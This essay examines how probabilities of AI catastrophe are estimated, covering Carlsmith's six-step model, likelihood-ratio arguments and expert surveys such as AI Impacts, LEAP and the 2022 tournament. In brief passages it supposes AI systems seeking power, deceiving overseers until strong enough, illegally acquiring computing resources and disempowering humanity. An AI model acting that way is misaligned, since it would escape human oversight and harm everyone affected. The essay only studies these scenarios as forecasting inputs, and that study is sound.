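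Insurers cope because they make many predictions at once. If an insurer gives each of 1,000 drivers a 6% chance of crashing, its predictions work well enough if about 60 crash, whichever drivers they are. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for any one person. Höltgen similarly thinks that probabilities are useful mainly when they add up to roughly the right number of events. With only a few very serious decisions, such as how to treat a patient's breast cancer, he thinks it is too much to hope that the errors will cancel out. He still allows that a method's past success gives some reason to trust its next prediction, but no method yet has a record of success for superintelligence.

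### How asteroid risk gets a number

No one has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of how likely this is. Scientists have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They extend this pattern to impacts larger than any observed. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions about physics, to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide.

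Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that impacts with ten times as much energy are ten times rarer. If impacts with one unit of energy happen once a year and a global catastrophe needs a million units, we should expect one such catastrophe every million years. The chance in any century is then about 1 in 10,000.

Extending a pattern this way isn't always safe. titotal does it with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, in which attacks were regularly less frequent the more people they killed. Extending the trend line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal tells readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover attacks whose death tolls differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the line has to continue for another factor of ten million. Over that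 distance, a slope steeper by just 0.5 would make the answer about 3,000 times smaller, and the slope in the study varied by more than that over time.

The asteroid estimate is more reliable because the same physics applies to large and small asteroids, and astronomers can also look for the large ones. We have no similar reason to expect that attempts to kill everyone would follow the pattern of ordinary terrorism.

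Even for asteroids, physics supplies only part of the answer. titotal notes that we have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect a large one. We can still calculate the danger if nobody acts, which helps a government decide whether to act. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this doesn't work for AI, because without human action there is no AI and therefore no risk. It is also hard to imagine companies making AI more capable while doing nothing to control it, because customers want products that do what they ask.

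Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe must therefore state what they assume people will do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that they also specify the period, the evidence and exactly what would count as extinction, since two estimates may differ only because they concern different circumstances.

The theory itself may also be wrong. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is mistaken and the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. No model can be used to calculate its own chance of being wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any forecaster who allows for this is partly guessing. They use the point against AI forecasts, but it also applies to asteroid estimates, which need some judgement too, though far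 less.

The closest AI equivalent of the asteroid model assumes that a machine as capable as a person would need to perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid estimate. Even if it were right, it would apply only to building the machine, not to whether people could control it.

### Multiplying the steps

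Another way to estimate the risk is to break a catastrophe into steps and give each one a credence. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Each credence in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

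| Step | Credence | One of his considerations |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Many useful tasks seem to need planning |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Tests may reveal many problems before release |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may give a warning |
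| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is still far short of this |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this step much |

The probability that all six happen is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Taking 10 percentage points off every credence gives 1.6%, while adding 10 points to each, up to a maximum of 100%, gives 12.7%. Few people could say whether they were 55%, 65% or 75% sure of the first step, but changes of this size in all six make the highest answer nearly eight times the lowest.

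Carlsmith reported that his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for each step, and that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He still thought a number would help people disagree more productively than a phrase like "significant risk" would.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the uncertainty in such calculations, found no published probabilities for the individual steps behind the new figure. Faster AI progress alone can't easily explain the increase, because making the first step certain and leaving the other five unchanged gives only 7.9%. He had probably become more worried about at least one of the later steps, but readers can't tell which.

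Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also give an answer that is much too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which made his chance of surviving all six (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage has shown some strength, so his chances at the next should rise.

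Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage would still be 50%, but if he survived it, his chance at the second would be 82%. At the outset, his chance of surviving all six would be about 27%. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid, but using 50% for every stage is a mistake because earlier successes make later ones more likely.

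Carlsmith warned that people might make this mistake with his own steps, because it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps had happened. People may also be reluctant to call any step almost certain, so adding steps tends to lower the result. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six. His credences of 65%, 35% and 20% again gave about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to the longer version.

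The product also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for ways AI might seize power without following all six steps, and he left out people's misuse of AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a further difficulty, "radical uncertainty", in which people can't think of all the events that matter. Credences in the six steps can't account for routes that nobody has imagined.

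*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about each step makes low risks more likely than people realise. Suppose a disaster requires all of six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%, so the average risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But about two times in three, three or more steps have the low value, and the risk is 2% or less. The essay applies this reasoning to out-of-control AI and concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

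The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't lower the figure that someone should act on. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution should still use the average of 4.7%, because the precaution matters most in the few high-risk cases. The essay also draws a better lesson, that finding out which case we are in would be very valuable.

Carlsmith's credences are judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither past cases nor a settled theory produced the 5%. But unlike Ed, Carlsmith gives reasons for each step, and a reader who finds one of them weak can change the credence for that step and see how the final probability changes. His reasons are good enough to show that the answer shouldn't be one in a billion, but they don't support 5% over 2% or 12%.

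### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman defended probabilities for events with no clear reference class in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus but was giving a personal view. Governments have to think about nuclear war, for instance, although countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. Hickman thinks much of the value of such forecasts comes from working through related questions, such as how much more likely nuclear war would become if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

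Hickman also points out that critics of these probabilities rely on rough ones of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. They give no number, but this is still a judgement about how likely an unprecedented event is, and the lack of past cases and theory counts against it as much as it does against a numerical estimate.

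To show how numbers can help, Hickman imagines one person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then cuts off electricity across the United States for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their different reactions show that they had also disagreed about the near future, which was not clear from their original estimates of catastrophe.

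The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the overall chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. Someone who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can raise their estimate to at most 1 in 10,000 after an attack. This error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only called catastrophe "very unlikely".

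Hickman's best evidence that such estimates respond to events is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which combined the views of many people. It rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But people broadly agreed about what would make an invasion more likely, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe.

### When rival theories predict the same present

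A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cited earlier, gives an argument for this worry. Its author calls a probability "canonical" if the available evidence would lead people with different reasonable theories to roughly the same number. The chance that a tracked asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, but the author argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe are not, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

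The argument uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one theory over another. If what we observed had a probability of 55% under one theory and 50% under its rival, the ratio is 1.1. We update by multiplying our starting odds by this ratio. Suppose two people are comparing a theory on which AI ends in catastrophe with one on which it doesn't. One starts with a credence of 50% in the catastrophe theory, and the other with 1%.

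| Starting credence | After evidence with a ratio of 1.1 | After evidence with a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91% |

Strong evidence brings people with different starting probabilities close together, but when the likelihood ratio is near 1, they end up almost where they began. The author thinks our evidence about advanced AI is of this weak kind. One theory might predict that advanced AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to deceive us, and another that companies and governments will keep it under control. Both theories predict much the same news today.

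Two people's starting credences could be very far apart, because a theory that seems simple to one may seem complicated to the other. The author compares each person's outlook to a programming language, where a shorter program means a simpler theory. In the mathematics the post uses, each extra binary digit halves a theory's starting probability. If the catastrophe theory is 10 digits shorter than its rival in the first person's language and 10 digits longer in the second's, the first person starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 for it and the second with about 1,000 to 1 against it. Evidence would have to favour catastrophe by about a million to one to bring the second person to where the first began.

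The author doesn't conclude that every number is equally good. A program can translate a theory from one language to the other, and its length limits how far apart the starting credences can be. But nobody has written these views of AI as programs, so we don't know how large that limit is.

In the comments, a reader objects that we have much more relevant evidence than this. People who argue about AI catastrophe rely on beliefs about how algorithms, economies and governments work, and we can check many of those beliefs now. The reader thinks a patient enough reasoner could settle the question from what people already know, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations as they built superintelligence. The reader also imagines a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. The inhabitants would know they were in danger because they understood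 physics.

The author accepts the meteor example because everyone agrees on the mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism for AI. More data won't settle that disagreement if the competing theories predict the data equally well, and more computing power can't supply the missing evidence. Even someone who could calculate the future position of every atom would still have to decide which arrangements count as "doom".

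The author is right that evidence can't decide between two theories that predict it equally well, however much of it there is. But the author assumes, without showing, that the total evidence about AI barely separates the theories. Even if each observation only slightly favors one theory, many observations together can favor it strongly. For example, 73 independent observations favoring the same theory, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, give a combined ratio of about 1,000. The author replies that some of the evidence will push people in opposite directions, as with the AI model that finds many security flaws. That will slow agreement, but it doesn't show that all the evidence cancels out.

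The author also claims that successful theories fit the present equally well once people have adjusted them. But adjusting a theory doesn't erase its earlier mistakes. If one theory gave an event a probability of 80% and another gave it 20%, the odds of the first relative to the second rise by a factor of 4 when the event happens, even if supporters of the second soon find an explanation.

The reader and the author are each right about some of Carlsmith's steps. Present evidence bears directly on whether companies can build AI that plans, whether they want to, and whether tests catch its faults. Someone who expected companies to prefer narrow tools that don't plan should become less confident if companies keep choosing AI that plans. But present evidence bears much less on the fifth step, whether AI that had done $1 trillion of damage would go on to take control from almost everyone. Suppose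 two people agreed that the first four steps were certain and both gave the last one 95%. If one gave the fifth step 40% and the other 2%, their estimates of catastrophe would still be 38% and 1.9%.

So the argument is a good reason to doubt that present evidence supports one exact probability of catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the evidence supports a range, and weaker still for probabilities of the early steps. It also applies less to whether people will build superintelligence than to what would happen afterwards, because rival views about building it lead to more predictions that we can check soon.

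The author suggests that two people with rival theories should look for an event that both think must come before a catastrophe. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources on its own. If both people agree that this must happen first, and both give it a 5% chance by 2040, neither can give more than a 5% chance to a catastrophe by then. They should also agree beforehand whether the event would raise or lower their estimates. Hickman's cyberattack meets this second condition, because both people agree it would make them more worried.

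## What do surveys and pooled forecasts measure?

When people have neither past cases nor a settled theory to forecast from, they often ask many experts for a probability or a date and combine the answers into a single number, called a pooled forecast. They then report, for example, that "experts expect" human-level AI by a certain year. A pooled forecast can accurately reflect what the experts think and still be a poor guide to what the evidence supports.

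Suppose 2,778 people measure the same table. Some read their rulers a little high and others a little low, and these mistakes mostly cancel in the average. But if all the rulers came from one factory that made them 5% too short, the average will be about 5% too long, however many people measure.

In autumn 2023, thousands of AI researchers answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They think that the respondents' familiarity with the technology helps them make educated guesses about its future, but add that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The respondents' opinions are evidence for someone who knows less than they do, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on whether they all use the probability scale in the same way.

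### Errors that do not average out

Suppose the evidence supports a certain probability, and each person's answer misses it by an amount with a standard deviation, or typical size, of s. If n people answer and the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the error in their average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The shared part of the variance, s²r, stays the same however many people answer. Only the private part, s²(1 − r)/n, shrinks as the number grows. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average is likely to be from the right figure. If s is 30 percentage points, the standard errors are:

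| People | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 15.9 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 13.7 points |
| 2,778 | 0.6 points | 13.4 points |

If the errors of 2,778 researchers have a correlation of only 0.2, their average forecast is no more accurate than the average of five people whose errors are independent. Going from 100 respondents to 2,778 makes the average about a quarter of a point more accurate.

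Nobody knows how correlated the errors in AI forecasts are, but the correlation is unlikely to be zero, because researchers read the same papers, try the same products and hear the same news. We can't estimate it from the answers alone, because a shared error moves them all in the same direction and doesn't widen their spread. With a correlation of 0.2, the answers would have a spread of about 27 points, the same as if the errors were independent and slightly smaller.

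People usually discover shared forecasting errors only after they learn what happened. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters (people selected for a very good record on short-range questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly close to the actual results.

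The standard error of about 0.6 points is still correct for estimating what the average researcher thinks. A mistake that all researchers share is part of what they think, so it doesn't make that estimate worse. Grace and colleagues similarly note that the confidence interval around their pooled forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because researchers had come to agree.

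### Who answers, and what they have thought about

A survey can also misrepresent opinion if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. Grace, in *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics of the AI Impacts survey, gives good reasons to think this was not a serious problem. The team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so the questions about extinction could not have affected most people's decision to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

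The median researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% in one version of the question. Critics suspected that people already worried about AI had pushed the figure up. Grace checked this by looking at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so worried respondents probably didn't raise the overall median.

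This check answers the critics but also raises a doubt about the number. The survey form explained "very little" with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". People who had thought enough to have their own views could choose a higher option. The group that had thought less about the question still gave 5%. Few of them can have reached that figure by weighing much evidence, so they gave a credence without having a position.

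Grace points out that even rough guesses from researchers disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is very good evidence against that claim because the claim is about opinion. Grace doesn't say that the forecasts are reliable.

### Tasks, occupations and lightning

The wording of a question may push everyone who reads it in the same direction. Grace and colleagues asked one randomly chosen group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

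The gap is surprising because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task could seemingly do every occupation. Chance differences between the groups can't easily explain the gap, since the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about when employers would use the machines, although both questions were only about what was feasible.

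Forecasts also depend on the form in which people give them. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by certain fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers. The median person asked for a date gave a 50% chance within 20 years, but the median person asked for the probability within 20 years gave 30%.

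*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes a much larger effect. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of beliefs about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

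Both formats can influence the answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because they don't think to write 0.00001%, while the lightning example encourages people to think in millions. The second format changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. One of the institute's researchers replied to Bouchard that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, a narrower problem than question wording in general. That seems right, but the narrower problem still matters for AI catastrophe because many people give it a very low probability.

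Differences this large suggest that many respondents had no number in mind before they read the question. Comparing surveys that use the same wording is safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers had almost certainly come to expect faster progress, though the surveys don't establish which date to believe. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

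### The panel and its 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people for forecasts every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with answers from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing. They can win prizes for accuracy, so the institute tries to write questions with clear rules for deciding who was right.

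The institute also checks who answers. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, compared with 14% of the experts the institute invited. Giving less weight to respondents with these ties hardly changed the results.

On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but when the institute combined all the experts' ranges, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 7% to 35%. The 18% figure leaves out both the disagreement between experts, which accounted for 47% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty, which accounted for the other 53%.

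Despite this care, the institute misreported one of its most quotable results. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average expert predicted 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

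titotal explains why this matters. Suppose an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer would be 28%.

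That calculation gives the probability of the panel's collective choice, which is how a footnote in the original report described the question. Forecasters were actually asked for a share of the votes, so the best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. For a panel of 57 people, titotal calculates a best answer of about 35% under squared error, which the institute uses for questions of this kind, and about 20% under absolute error. The best answer is the mean of the possible results under squared error and the median under absolute error. Here the median is the low vote that would follow if progress wasn't rapid.

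Experts with very different beliefs can also make the same prediction about the panel. Suppose an expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If this expert predicts that 23% will choose "rapid", their credence in rapid progress is only about 4%, because 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 ≈ 0.23. An expert who makes the same prediction but expects every panellist to be right has a credence of 23%.

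Bouchard compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all or nearly none will, so Bouchard thinks someone who is 51% sure of an eruption should answer 100%. But under squared error, which the Brier score uses, they should answer 51%. The question then reveals a person's credence if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right. However, panellists are much less likely to agree about the speed of AI progress than about an eruption, and few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

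The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so nobody could score a direct forecast of "rapid progress", but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still give a useful forecast of what everyone else would say. Karger also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence.

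This is a good defence of asking the question, but not of relying on it alone to learn what experts believe. titotal suggests asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress, then asking how the panel will vote. The first answer would show readers what the experts think about AI, and the institute could score the second.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The same issue affects the panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A "very good" professional is one at the 90th percentile,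 so this standard is lower than superintelligence. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as a system that exceeds the top human performance on most such work, which is harder to achieve.

Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80% and, under the same assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

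The dates assume that the panel will agree at some time before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%, and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. These figures are rough, because the medians come from separate answers, possibly from different experts.

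The experts were also forecasting what a panel would agree on, and a panel can be wrong. Suppose an expert is certain that the panel will recognise AGI if it exists, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly announce it if it doesn't. If that expert answers 80%, their credence in AGI itself is 75%. The difference is much smaller than for the 23%, because false alarms matter less when the event is likely. The institute also plans to run the panel for at least three years, so there may be no panel in 2099.

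LEAP gives better information about how opinions are changing. In its first round, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and repeated the question nine months later. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. This change can't come from new wording or a different sample, because both stayed the same.

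Panels can also show what people's opinions depend on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be, but give different overall probabilities because they disagree about how fast progress will be. A single average would not show that they disagree only about speed.

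### Medians, averages and odds

Whoever runs a survey has to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five people estimate the probability of superintelligence by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, the middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% |
| Ordinary average | 24% |

The ministers in the earlier example should buy their preparations if the probability is above 10%. With the same five opinions, they would buy them under two of these methods but not under the third.

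The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. If the person at 90% moved to 99.9%, the median would stay at 5%. This is useful if extreme answers are mostly careless, but it loses information if the person at 90% knows something the others don't. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the five has the right probability but has no idea which.

To take the geometric mean of odds, we turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the fifth root because there are five people, and turn the result back into a probability. Very low and very high answers affect this result more than they affect an ordinary average. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the 1% forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average drops only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean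 of odds drops to 1.0%. The method also handles shared evidence well, since evidence that doubles everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds.

But if one person answers 0%, the geometric mean becomes 0% whatever the others answer. This made the method unusable for the AI Impacts survey, where many of the curves fitted to people's answers came extremely close to 0 or 1. Averaging dates was no better, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean time until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

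Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This may not be any single expert's view. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. On the occupations question, many answers for 2080 and 2100 were close to either 0 or 1, so an average near the middle would match almost nobody's answer.

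None of these methods distinguishes shared evidence from separate evidence. Suppose two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and each then reads a test result that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they read the same result, the combined estimate should stay at 80%. If they read two independent results, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or about 94%. Every method in the table gives 80% in both cases. To choose between 80% and 94%, we have to ask the doctors whether they read the same result.

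### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange reasons. The experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and arguments, and then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The method assumes that people revise their answers because they read a better argument, not because they want to be near the middle of the group.

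If experts only copy each other, their answers will agree more and look more reliable without being more reliable. Suppose 20 experts start with errors of 30 points and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, so the standard error of their average is 14.7 points. Discussion reduces their errors to 20 points but raises the correlation to 0.6. The spread of their answers falls by more than half, from about 27 points to 13, but the standard error of their average rises to 15.7.

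The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, experts give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. They get more weight if their ranges are well calibrated and narrow enough to be informative. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 of 20 answers may get no weight.

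Cooke's method assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the question that matters. This is plausible when engineers estimate how often one kind of valve fails after answering test questions about similar valves. For superintelligence, organisers could write test questions about computing costs or the results of recent AI systems, but not about whether people had managed to build a superintelligence.

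### Room for "don't know"

All these methods start by collecting a number from each respondent, and people often give one even when they have no opinion. In an American study from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

Offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's result a great deal, and not always in an obvious direction. Suppose 100 researchers give a probability of AI catastrophe. Sixty have never thought about it and write 5% because it sounds small. Of the other forty, thirty say 1% and ten say 50%. The median is 5% and the average is 8.3%. If the sixty choose "don't know" instead, the median falls to 1% and the average rises to 13.3%.

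When a survey offers a "Don't know" option, the estimates come from people who have thought about the question, but those people no longer represent researchers in general. "Don't know" is also chosen by people in a hurry and by careful, knowledgeable people who dislike giving exact numbers. Those who still give an estimate may therefore be more confident than the rest without being better informed. Surveys should report how many people chose "Don't know", because a 1% median from forty people out of a hundred is a different finding from a 1% median from all of them.

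A missing option can have a similar effect. Bouchard's first complaint about LEAP's three scenarios was that even "slow progress" included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panellists who expected less had no lower scenario to choose. A member of the LEAP team replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panellists who expected almost no progress would have had the same option available as those who believed the progress had already happened.

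Survey designers could let people give a number and also say "don't know" by asking for a credence, a range, and whether they have settled on an answer. For example, a researcher could give 17% for superintelligence by 2100, with a range of 5% to 50%, and tick a box for "no position yet".

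## Do good forecasting records show whose numbers to trust?

A pooled forecast usually gives every person's answer equal weight. Giving more weight to people who have forecast other events well seems sensible. The fullest test of this idea for AI catastrophe is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, because some of its questions now have answers.

### The 2022 tournament

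The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but the same summary includes answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it lists.

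According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, and everyone debated again before giving new individual forecasts. Participants could win money for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

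The AI experts and the superforecasters finished far apart:

| By 2100, AI will | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted the second outcome as extinction. The AI experts also disagreed with one another, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

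Participants were paid to argue for months, but hardly anyone changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is easier to explain if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views than if they carefully weighed clues about the distant future. They may have done this more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range.

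Participants recall more mundane obstacles. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the debate was spread over far too many questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But poor conditions can't be the whole explanation, because when the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their answers.

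Alexander also points out that the two groups agreed where good records existed, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other participants' answers, may not show whether to trust superforecasters or experts. The people who scored best gave lower estimates of extinction caused by AI, with a median of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known their colleagues well.

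### The first 38 answers

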